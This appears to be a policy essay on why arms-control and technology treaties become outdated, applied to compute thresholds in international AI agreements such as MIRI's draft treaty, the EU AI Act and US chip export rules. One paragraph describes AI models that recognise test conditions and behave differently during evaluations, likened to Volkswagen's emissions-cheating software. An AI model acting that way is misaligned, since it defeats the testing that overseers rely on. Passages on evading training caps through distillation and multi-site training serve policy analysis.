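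Other early rules on new weapons relied on poor forecasts. Lamberth and Scharre write that when governments banned the bombing of "undefended" cities in 1907, they did not foresee how weak air defences would be. Before sinking a merchant ship, submarine crews had to surface, give warning and take the ship's crew on board. Germany tried to comply at first in the First World War, but a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship. Governments had correctly expected these weapons to cause great suffering but misjudged how armed forces would use them, so they wrote rules that crews could follow only at great risk.

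### Mining rules without mines

Technology can also arrive later than a treaty's drafters expect. In the 1970s many governments believed that companies would soon collect metal-rich nodules from the deep ocean floor. Developing countries wanted a share of the profits, and those that mined nickel, copper or cobalt on land feared that prices would collapse.

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) included detailed rules for seabed mining, an industry that did not exist. It set up an international authority with its own mining company, called the Enterprise. It also limited seabed production and required private miners to sell technology to the Enterprise on fair terms. The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign, largely because of these rules.

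Metal prices then fell, mines on land met demand, and commercial seabed mining did not begin. In July 1994, a few months before the convention took effect, governments adopted a second agreement that removed the production limits and the compulsory technology sales. It also required the Enterprise to begin mining through joint ventures on commercial terms. The United States still did not join the convention.

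The wrong forecast did damage. Several rich countries stayed out of a treaty on navigation, fishing and coastal waters for twelve years because they objected to its rules for mines that nobody had opened. But the forecast was only part of the reason for the rewrite. The preamble to the 1994 agreement refers to political and economic changes, especially a growing reliance on market principles. Many governments of the 1990s would have disliked production quotas even if mining had started on time.

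### An export limit that rose more than 400-fold

US export controls on powerful computers are the closest precedent for a compute threshold. Officials feared that other countries would use the machines to design weapons, so exporters needed a licence to sell certain countries any computer above a set speed. Officials measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS.

The legal scholar Maas, in *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'*, counts six revisions to the export limit on computing power in under a decade, from 195 MTOPS in 1991 to 85,000 by 2001. The detailed figures come mostly from two reports by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors, *Export Controls* (2000) and its follow-up, *Export Controls* (2002). From 1996 on, the table gives the limits for a group of countries that included China, Russia and India.

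| Date | Licence limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 (threshold for a "supercomputer") |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Between 1991 and 2001 the export-control limit on computer performance rose about 436-fold, doubling roughly every 14 months. Without these increases, officials would have had to license ordinary products. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). Under the 1996 rules, a Chinese military buyer would have needed a licence for any of them.

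Raising the limit also could not stop buyers from linking many small, uncontrolled computers into a cluster. By May 1999, engineers had used readily available parts to build clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the president set more than a year later. Government and industry experts told GAO that MTOPS was no longer a valid measure because it did not account for clustering or new processor designs. Officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, added that clusters were harder to run than to build, so the controls may still have slowed some buyers.

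GAO also criticised the reasons that presidents gave for raising the limits. Their reports to Congress discussed which computers other countries could already buy, but did not explain how the newly permitted uses would affect US security. The limit was originally based on an estimate of what was dangerous, but later followed what was on sale. Even the original limit was only loosely related to danger, since, as McLoughlin and Fergusson note, engineers designed the first atomic bombs with slide rules.

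The president could change the American limits without asking another country. International control lists have often changed more slowly. Nelson's 2022 article describes how the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts exports that could help someone build a nuclear bomb, updated its list only in the early 1990s, after Iran had exploited the gaps. In 2013 a similar group, the Wassenaar Arrangement, expanded its list to include software for breaking into networks. The wording was so broad that it also covered tools for defending networks, and the US government had to renegotiate it after companies protested.

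### Why drafters fall behind

In 2001 the legal scholar Colin Picker argued that technology is a general force that creates, changes and destroys international law, and that lawyers miss this because they study one treaty at a time. Maas's article *International Law Does Not Compute* applies this history to AI and distinguishes technologies that change a legal situation directly, by allowing new behaviour, from those that change it indirectly, by changing what states want. Clustering had a direct effect because it let buyers get around the limits. Bomber aircraft had an indirect effect because the balloon declaration still covered them, but governments no longer wanted to be bound by it.

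Better wording might deal with a direct effect of new technology, such as the gas canisters at Ypres, but it will not keep a government in an agreement that it no longer wants. According to Chesterman's review in *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), Maas's 2025 book on AI governance recommends rules about AI systems' capabilities over bans on particular techniques. *Treaty Stasis* similarly defends treaties that set out general principles, because states can apply these to activities that nobody foresaw. But the ABM Treaty's definition was also general, and lawyers still argued over it for eight years.

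Nelson looks for the cause in the negotiations themselves. She argues that negotiators usually face Knightian uncertainty, in which the odds are unknown, so they imagine the worst case and try to limit its damage by capping the number of weapons. Caps make an agreement easier to reach but do not necessarily make it last. She quotes the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, who complained in 1985 that negotiators since SALT I had concentrated on numbers and neglected weapons improvements that made war more likely. Nelson (2026), in *The Arms Control Paradox*, adds that growing uncertainty makes new agreements both more urgent and harder to reach.

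Nelson's theory describes the SALT I launcher freeze well, but missing information explains only part of what went wrong. The negotiators knew about MIRVs, and the ABM drafters knew that something like lasers might be developed, so they lacked agreement more than knowledge. Ignorance better explains the rules on submarines and seabed mining. Nelson bases her general claim that caps produce less durable agreements partly on her own unpublished data, so other researchers could not check it from the paper.

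### Did technology or politics end these agreements?

Many scholars would say that more treaties fail because of politics than because of technology. Kravik (2021), in *An analysis of stagnation in multilateral law-making*, notes that the great powers cannot currently agree on new binding rules. Chesterman similarly criticizes Maas's book for often discussing what "we" should do about AI, since states and companies hold different kinds of power and may have little reason to use them for a common purpose. Chesterman also thinks major changes in international institutions usually follow a crisis.

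Japan's exit from the naval treaties supports this view. By 1934 Japan had occupied Manchuria and left the League of Nations, and its naval leaders would no longer accept a smaller fleet than the American or British one. That December, Japan gave the two years' notice needed to end the Washington treaty. The parties had already capped cruisers in 1930, so cruisers were not the reason. Japan's navy wanted to be rid of the cap on battleships because it still constrained Japan. The treaty had limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, and Japan then built the *Yamato*, which was over 60,000 tons and had 18-inch guns.

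New START also ended mostly for political reasons. The treaty allowed a single extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021, and it expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Russia had suspended its participation three years earlier, during its war in Ukraine. The missiles, submarines and bombers that the treaty counted still made up most of both countries' long-range nuclear forces, so its limits were still relevant. In September 2025, President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to them for another year if the United States did the same. New weapons did make a replacement harder to negotiate, because the two sides would have had to agree on which of them to include.

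The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, is a more disputed example. Nelson blames its collapse on disputes over newer technologies, including missiles and drones. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recounts that the United States withdrew in 2019 because of Russian non-compliance. The United States had objected to a ground-launched cruise missile, a type the treaty plainly banned. If the accusation was correct, Russia broke a rule that still applied, and the treaty failed more because of cheating than because of obsolescence.

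Technology and politics are hard to separate because technology changes how much states give up by limiting a weapon. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control mostly succeeds for weapons without much military value. When a state leaves a treaty because an invention has made a weapon more valuable, the decision looks political, but the invention helped cause it. The balloon declaration is the clearest example. The case for a technological cause is much weaker for Japan's decision in 1934 and for the INF Treaty.

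Political relations also affected whether states updated treaties that new technology had undermined. The main naval powers closed the cruiser gap in 1930, while they still wanted the treaty system, and governments rewrote the seabed rules once most of them had accepted market principles. The United States and the Soviet Union did not sign a treaty cutting the number of warheads on their long-range missiles until 1991, more than twenty years after the first MIRVs entered service. They had known how to count warheads long before, but until the late 1980s the Soviet Union would not accept the inspections needed to check the count.

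## Which limits in an AI agreement would go out of date first?

A fixed cap on training compute would probably go out of date first. Recent central estimates of algorithmic progress imply that developers could do ten times as much with the same compute after 15 months to two and a half years, though the error ranges run from seven months to never. Limits on the size of chip clusters would weaken for the same reason. Rules about particular uses of AI could stay relevant for decades, but inspectors would struggle to check them. Numerical limits are easy to verify, so negotiators have to choose between durability and ease of enforcement.

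### Five things to limit

Nobody can measure danger directly, so an agreement has to limit something that tends to go with it:

| What the agreement limits | What it stands in for | How parties could check it | What would break the link to danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | How capable a new model will be | Developers' reports, inspectors at data centres | Better algorithms and data; gains made after training |
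| Chips and data centres | How much training a state could do | Sales records, satellite images, power use, visits | Falling compute needs; many small sites working together |
| Compute used to run models | How much work AI does, and how long it computes on each problem | Meters and logs at data centres | Cheaper running; harmful work that looks like ordinary work |
| Measured capabilities | What a model could do if someone misused it or lost control of it | Tests of the finished model | Tests that become too easy; models that behave differently under test |
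| Named uses | The harm itself | Incident reports, whistleblowers, spying | Secrecy; new uses; accidents that nobody intended |

Compute has the advantage that developers and inspectors can calculate it before training starts, from the number of chips and the length of the run. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt work on superintelligence, published a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI would have preferred to limit capabilities, but it chose to limit compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

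### How fast a compute cap loosens

As algorithms improve, a fixed compute cap permits more capable models. If efficiency triples every year, developers under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP can lawfully build the equivalent of a 10²⁵ FLOP model after about 2.1 years and of a 10²⁶ FLOP model after about 4.2 years. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, these times fall to one year and two years.

Three recent works give different rates. They are Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), and Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The last two columns show what each rate would mean for a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP:

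| Source | Yearly gain in efficiency (range) | Years until the cap permits a 10²⁵ model | Years until it permits a 10²⁶ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5 times (1.5 to 7.5) | 2.5 (1.1 to 5.5) | 5.0 (2.3 to 11) |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon* | 3.5 times (1.9 to 37) | 1.8 (0.6 to 3.5) | 3.6 (1.3 to 6.9) |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times (1 to 50) | 1.3 (0.6 to never) | 2.6 (1.2 to never) |

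The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Tadepalli relies mainly on how fast the compute needed to *run* a model at a fixed test score has fallen, which is only indirect evidence about training. The time-horizon estimate takes the growth in METR's time horizons and subtracts the part that extra training compute explains.

Ho and colleagues put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability, then examined three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family share the same methods but differ in compute, so comparing them isolates the effect of compute on capability. The rest of the progress is due to algorithms. The estimated gain from algorithms was 4 times a year based on one family, 5 based on another and 20 based on the newest. The researchers distrust the highest figure but found no good reason to drop it.

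The same analysis suggests that a cap would cut the pace of AI progress by a little under half, on its central estimate. Frontier models gained about 0.55 points a year on the scale, and with training compute frozen, algorithms alone would have added about 0.3 (range 0.1 to 0.5). Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, also assumes that even a cap below today's usual levels would not pause AI, because data and algorithms would keep improving.

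Negotiators could write a cap that falls every year, but they would have to guess how fast it should fall. If the cap falls to a third each year while efficiency rises sixfold, the limit loosens by a factor of 2 a year, or 32 over five years. If efficiency rises only 1.5 times a year, the limit tightens by a factor of 2 a year and eventually blocks models that were harmless and lawful when the agreement was signed.

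### Would a cap slow the algorithms too?

Supporters of compute limits can reasonably reply that the rates in the table might not continue under a treaty, because they come from years when compute was growing fast. Researchers test new methods by training models, so less compute means fewer experiments and slower algorithmic progress.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) supports part of this reply. Earlier researchers had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. But some methods save a lot of compute only in large training runs. Because training runs grew every year, measured efficiency could rise without any new inventions. A cap on the size of training runs would end that part of the gain.

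A cap on the size of each run does not limit the number of runs, however. A company that had planned one run of 10²⁶ FLOP could use the same chips for a hundred runs of 10²⁴ or ten thousand experiments of 10²², and it might learn more about algorithms than it would have from the single large run. To slow research, an agreement would also have to limit the total stock of chips or control medium-sized experiments.

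Economists also disagree about how much AI research depends on compute. Tadepalli cites estimates of how easily researchers can replace compute, which range from not at all to fairly easily. Tadepalli also models whether AI could keep speeding up its own development without more chips or human staff. On the central figures, each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the factor of 2 needed to sustain the process. The acceleration sustained itself in 49% of the simulations.

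Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of such an acceleration. The model also leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments, which supporters of a cap are counting on. The model does give a reason to seek better measurements before trusting a cap to restrain algorithms. Tadepalli finds that the rate of efficiency gains accounts for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs together.

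### Routes round a training cap

Developers can also get more from a model without a larger training run by letting it work through many intermediate steps before it answers, which is called *reasoning at run time*. OpenAI's o1 made the technique prominent in September 2024. Ho and colleagues found that anyone who extended the trend in capabilities that month would have underestimated the next year's progress, and that every model to set a new record after October 2024 used reasoning.

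They also found that the pace of improvement had almost doubled, from 0.35 to 0.69 points a year. But the best-fitting date for the change was April 2024, several months before o1, so reasoning is probably not the whole explanation.

This route also makes inspection harder. MIRI's drafters suggest connecting chips with slow cables, because training has needed much faster connections than running a finished model. But developers teach models to reason largely by having them attempt problems and rewarding good attempts. Much of that work is running the model, so the difference inspectors would rely on is becoming less clear.

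*Distillation* means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek retrained several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its R1 model. Training uses about 6 FLOP per parameter (one of the model's internal numbers) for each token, or piece of a word. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and a model with 32 billion parameters went through them twice, retraining it took roughly 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, far below any limit that governments have seriously considered.

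Distillation mostly spreads abilities that already exist, so it is a bigger problem for a treaty meant to prevent misuse than for one meant to prevent superintelligence. A new cap on training compute would not remove the existing models that smaller ones can be distilled from. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them.

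*Training at many sites* undermines limits on data centres. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines spread across three continents, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips. The run used a trillion tokens, or about 6 × 10²² FLOP. That was well behind the frontier, but it showed that a developer does not need one large building. The drafters at MIRI think intelligence agencies could easily find a site with 100,000 H100s and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

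### The EU's adjustable threshold

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, shows how legislators can plan for a threshold to go out of date. Under Article 51, officials presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It may argue that its model does not pose these risks.

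The Act gives the Commission two ways to deal with an outdated threshold. It can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary law, and the Act lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can object within three months, or six if it extends the deadline. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, using evidence such as test scores and the number of users. Under the Act's preamble, compute used to generate training data counts toward the threshold, which covers at least some distillation.

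Even with these powers, the Commission has to decide what the compute threshold should cover. If efficiency has tripled every year since the Act took effect in August 2024, a developer can now use less than a tenth of the compute to match a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP at that time. The threshold should therefore fall if it is meant to keep covering the same abilities. But companies are also using far more compute, so the threshold should rise, as the American limits on computer exports did in the 1990s, if it is meant to cover only the leading models.

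The EU's AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model that worried officials in 2024 could therefore drop out of the category because other models had overtaken it, even though it was no safer than before. This matters less for the EU than it would for a treaty that banned models, because the Act only requires more testing and reporting from developers whose models are above the threshold.

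### Renting chips instead of buying them

The United States recently closed a gap in its export rules, which covered shipments of chips but not remote use of them. It has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export controls, had advised in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to them, and it confirmed this in 2014 (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in another country that nobody could have shipped to it without a licence. Exporters already needed a licence to supply such chips to Chinese-owned companies abroad, as BIS (2026) reminded them in May, but that requirement did not stop a Chinese company from renting chips it did not own.

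A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said it was meant to bring remote access to chips into line with the controls on physical shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides companies based in China, or in certain other countries, with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The rule also covers chips whose owner starts serving such customers later. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

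By the conversion in MIRI's draft, 12 million units equals about 758 H100s. At the speed assumed in the draft, that many chips could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in about 15 days and a 10²⁵ run in about five months. A Chinese customer could therefore stay under the American limit and train a model that MIRI would ban. The American rule is meant to slow a competitor's largest projects, and a treaty that copied its number would be using a limit set for that purpose.

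The rule counts data centres together if their operators have linked them to share work, so a company cannot escape it by splitting an order between connected sites. The definition may not cover a customer who rents from unrelated operators and connects the machines itself. Training this way would be slow today, but better methods for training across many sites would make this loophole more useful.

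The US government took four years to extend its chip controls to rented computing, even though it needed no other country's consent. Over four years, threefold annual progress would loosen a compute cap by a factor of 81.

### The limits in MIRI's draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets much lower limits than either of these rules:

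| Activity | Level | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Training a new model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site; approved methods only |
| Training a new model | Below 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Holding connected AI chips | More than 16 H100s or the equivalent | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

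The drafters deliberately set the main cap below the frontier of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The drafters call their numbers guesses, and they chose low ones because nobody knows what scale would be dangerous.

The chip limit supports the training limits. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Few private individuals own that many, so the rule would rarely affect hobbyists. But if training efficiency triples every year, a single H100 could do the work of sixteen after about two and a half years. The draft also rates chips by multiplying their speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 runs about twice as fast with 8-bit arithmetic as with 16-bit but gets the same rating, so developers who learn to train with fewer bits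 gain speed that doesn't count toward the chip limit.

MIRI's answer is to restrict research as well. The draft covers four kinds:

- better ways to train general-purpose models;
- methods for training outside monitored facilities, or for getting round the thresholds;
- advances in making AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

An international office would decide which projects to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Like Miotti, the drafters fear that better algorithms would otherwise reduce the compute needed for training until it is too little to monitor. They also fear sudden jumps in efficiency. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut compute needs by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years' progress at the usual rate.

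The drafters' reasoning about compute is sound, but a ban on ideas would be much harder to verify than a ban on large data centres. The draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers, auditors inside sensitive organisations and checks on where researchers work. The drafters think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

That estimate leaves out research done by AI. In August 2025 the drafters judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so the draft lets those models keep running on monitored chips. By October 2026 this assumption, one of the draft's main ones, had become doubtful, because METR had estimated that AI was causing most of a large acceleration in Anthropic's research. A treaty signed now would have to control what models do as well as how developers train them,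 which MIRI itself considers harder.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes nearly the opposite policy on research. Under its "Plan A", the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies advance slowly together. Governments could then see which methods were changing and adjust their limits. But outsiders could use the published methods too, so the plan would depend even more on controlling chips.

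#### Who could change the numbers

The head of the draft's technical body could change the training thresholds, the cluster limit or the boundaries of restricted research immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. They could also amend the treaty itself by consensus, and the other parties would have no vote.

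This procedure is fast enough to deal with another invention like the transformer, but a tighter limit would last beyond a month only if both governments wanted it. The government that had gained more from the invention would have a reason to object. Review conferences every three years would be too infrequent to solve this problem, because efficiency would rise 27-fold between conferences if it tripled each year, and 216-fold if it grew sixfold each year.

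### Limiting capabilities or uses

A limit on capability would not loosen as algorithms improved. A rule against models that can guide a beginner through making a pathogen would apply equally whether training took 10²⁶ FLOP or 10²². But capability tests become too easy within a few years, and evaluators can run them only after the model exists, when someone could already steal or misuse it.

Combining many tests would slow the first problem. The index built by Ho and colleagues can compare models that never took the same test, so evaluators can add harder tests as old ones stop being useful. A treaty could in principle forbid any model above a certain score, but the researchers' caveats show that the score would be hard to agree on. The ten best models were within about 0.2 points of one another, or less than five months of progress, so small choices in method could decide which ones were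 legal. For example, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight. Some companies' models are also unusually good at coding and weaker at vision, which a single average hides.

The index would also be prone to false alarms. In simulations, it usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but when the pace had not changed, it still signalled an acceleration 38% of the time. A government might inspect a company on the basis of such a signal, but would hardly shut one down.

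Models may also behave differently during tests. Since 2025 developers have reported finding statements in models' reasoning that a task looks like a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because engineers had deliberately written software that detected test conditions and reduced pollution only then. A model might learn to do something similar without its developer's knowledge. Even if a model behaves normally during a test, the result can go out of date, because a new way of prompting the same model may bring out abilities that the testers missed.

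Rules about specific uses avoid most of these measurement problems. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Better algorithms do not make that commitment obsolete. But neither country can inspect the other's command systems, and a rule about uses does not stop a general-purpose model from causing harm its developer never intended.

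Compute thresholds would age better if crossing one led to tests instead of a ban, because negotiators could set them lower. Suppose negotiators worry about models as capable as those that take 10²⁶ FLOP to train when the agreement is signed. If they require tests above 10²⁴ FLOP, and the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, developers will need about four years before they can build such a model without triggering the tests. Until then, the main drawback is some unnecessary testing. A ban above 10²⁴ FLOP would last just as long, but it would also forbid every harmless model between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP.

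## How have treaties kept up with changing technology?

Some treaties have kept up with new technology because their drafters gave the parties a quick way to change technical rules, or chose words broad enough to cover inventions nobody had foreseen. Under the fastest procedures, changes take effect within six to eighteen months without new ratification, the formal consent that often requires a vote in a national parliament. But states first have to agree that a rule needs changing, which can take years. In one of the quicker cases, 27 months passed between the unexpected development and the new rule, long enough for AI time horizons to double four to eight times.

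| Method | Who decides, and by what vote | New ratification? | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustment (Montreal Protocol) | All parties; two-thirds, with majorities of both developed and developing countries | No, and it binds every party | Six months from official notice |
| Amendment (Montreal Protocol) | All parties; two-thirds | Yes, and it binds only states that ratify | 19 to 27 months so far |
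| Tacit acceptance (shipping safety) | A committee open to all parties; two-thirds | No, but a state can object and stay outside the change | At least 18 months |
| Change to a technical list (Chemical Weapons Convention) | Passes if no party objects; otherwise the parties' annual conference decides | No | 180 days from official notice |
| Separate protocol (nuclear inspections) | An agency's board approves a model text, and each state signs its own version | Usually | Varies by state, often years |

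### A framework first, then limits

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Governments were not sure enough of the science to agree on cuts. In March 1985 they adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, a *framework convention*, which sets a shared aim and a procedure for adding binding rules later. The convention committed them to research but did not limit CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs within about ten years. It took effect in January 1989.

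The Montreal Protocol's original plan to halve CFC production and consumption soon looked inadequate, but its drafters had provided for *adjustments*. These let the parties change the size and timing of cuts for any chemical already on the protocol's lists, and they bind even parties that voted against them. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment.

At a meeting in London in June 1990, the parties tightened the CFC limits by adjustment, requiring a complete phase-out by 2000, and added chemicals such as carbon tetrachloride by amendment. The adjustment took effect in eight months and the amendment in 25. In 1992 the parties moved the CFC phase-out up to 1996. Evidence for such decisions came from expert panels, which review the science and the available substitutes at least every four years.

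The parties have always agreed on adjustments by consensus, so the voting rule was probably not the main reason for this success. Chemical companies also helped by developing substitutes for CFCs. AI developers know of no substitute for large training runs that offers the same benefits without the risks.

Finke suggests a similar two-stage agreement for AI. Ozone loss was slow and roughly linear, so governments had time to begin with research. AI advances much faster, so Finke would begin with limits and let states work out later when to loosen them. This would avoid a dangerous delay, but states would have to accept limits when they were least sure they needed them.

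### Silence as consent

The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea covers matters such as lifeboats, fire protection and navigation equipment. Under its 1960 version, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the parties had formally accepted it. Many governments never got round to accepting amendments, and none of those adopted between 1966 and 1973 took effect.

The 1974 version of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea introduced *tacit acceptance*, under which silence counts as consent. A committee of the International Maritime Organization, a UN agency, adopts a technical change. The change counts as accepted after a set period of at least a year, unless more than a third of the parties object or the objecting parties own at least half of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage. It takes effect six months after acceptance. Following the attacks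 of 11 September 2001, governments used this procedure for new security rules on ships and ports, which they adopted in December 2002 and which took effect in July 2004.

A state gains little by staying outside such a change, because its ships still have to use foreign ports, where inspectors can detain them. A data centre never has to enter another country, though its owner may need foreign chips. The blocking rule would also be awkward for AI, because if negotiators replaced tonnage with computing power, the United States could probably block any change by itself.

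### Bans by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 combines a broad ban with detailed lists, called schedules. Under Article II, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or farming, and holds it in types and amounts that fit that purpose. The ban therefore covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet. The schedules, which list chemicals that parties must declare and open to inspection, do need updating.

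The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules do not list chlorine because industry uses so much of it. The convention's investigators could still treat it as a chemical weapon when they concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped it on the town of Douma in April 2018.

In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. Britain accused Russia of breaking the Chemical Weapons Convention, although Novichoks were not on its schedules of controlled chemicals. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals to the schedules. Russia objected and made narrower proposals. The parties agreed on a compromise in November 2019, which took effect in June 2020. Two months later, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader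 Alexei Navalny with a related agent that was still not on the schedules.

The convention did not list Novichok. This gap affected what states had to declare and what inspectors could routinely check, but it did not make the weapon legal. *Convergent Flexibility* (Canfil, 2026) overlooks Article II when it argues that the gap prevented states from accusing Russia of a breach.

Canfil's wider argument does not depend on that example. It distinguishes *vague* words, which have unclear boundaries, from *general* words, which cover a broad class of things. A park's 1885 ban on "horse-drawn carriages" would not have covered the first cars a year later, but a ban on "vehicles" would have.

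To test the idea, Canfil asked 450 lawyers and advanced law students to write legal advice about an imaginary treaty in 2039. The treaty allowed each country 1,000 "restricted" satellites, and participants had to advise whether a newly invented satellite counted towards that limit. Some read a specific definition and others a more general one. The satellite was either an ordinary improvement or had a kind of orbit that the drafters had not considered. Some participants advised a neutral registry, while others advised the government that had invented the satellite and wanted to launch it.

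Participants tended to apply the limit to the ordinary satellite under either definition, but to the unusual one only under the general definition. Those advising the inventor's government wrote more about protecting the country's credibility, but the difference in their conclusions was not statistically significant.

The result is encouraging for broadly worded AI rules. But the participants were competing for prizes in a writing contest and faced no pressure from a real president to reach a different answer. Lawyers in the Reagan administration did face that pressure, and they found a way to avoid a fairly general definition in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

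A ban based on purpose would also be harder to apply to AI than to chemicals, because the owner of a general-purpose model may intend only lawful uses and still lose control of it. But an AI treaty could copy the two-part structure, with a general ban on releasing models that people cannot control and an adjustable list of training runs that inspectors must examine.

### Broad bans and inspections

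The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, whatever their origin or method of production. It predates genetic engineering, but its wording covers pathogens designed with gene editing or AI. However, the convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a vast secret weapons programme, which Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. States began negotiating an inspection system in 1995, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, and states still have not agreed on one.

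Broad wording has kept the Biological Weapons Convention relevant but does not help anyone find violations. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, expect this weakness to matter more as AI becomes part of practical work in biology. They warn that a deadly capability could emerge before anyone can be confident that a weapons programme exists.

Nuclear inspections improved after inspectors missed a hidden weapons programme in Iraq. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors mainly checked the nuclear material that states had declared, and they discovered Iraq's programme only in 1991, after the Gulf War.

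Amending the NPT would have required the approval of a majority of its parties, including all five recognised nuclear powers and every party on the IAEA's board. In May 1997 the board instead approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that each state can sign separately. It gives inspectors more information about research, uranium mines and equipment factories. Inspectors can also visit more places at short notice and collect samples that might contain traces of undeclared work.

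More than 140 states have brought an Additional Protocol into force. The United States signed its protocol in 1998 but did not bring it into force until 2009. Adopting protocols state by state let willing states go ahead without waiting for the rest, but a government with something to hide can refuse to sign. Iran applied its protocol provisionally from 2016 and stopped in 2021.

### From surprise to rule

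The table compares these delays with two growth rates for AI time horizons, doubling every 7 months and doubling every 3.6 months. The last column gives the factor by which a fixed compute cap would loosen if training efficiency tripled every year.

| Surprise | New rule | Delay | Doublings at 7 months | Doublings at 3.6 months | Loosening of a compute cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salisbury poisoning, March 2018 | New schedules in force, June 2020 | 27 months | 3.9 | 7.5 | 12 times |
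| Attacks of September 2001 | Ship security rules in force, July 2004 | 34 months | 4.9 | 9.4 | 22 times |
| Ozone hole reported, May 1985 | Montreal Protocol in force, January 1989 | 44 months | 6.3 | 12 | 56 times |
| Iraq's programme found, mid-1991 | Model Additional Protocol approved, May 1997 | About 70 months | 10 | 19 | About 600 times |

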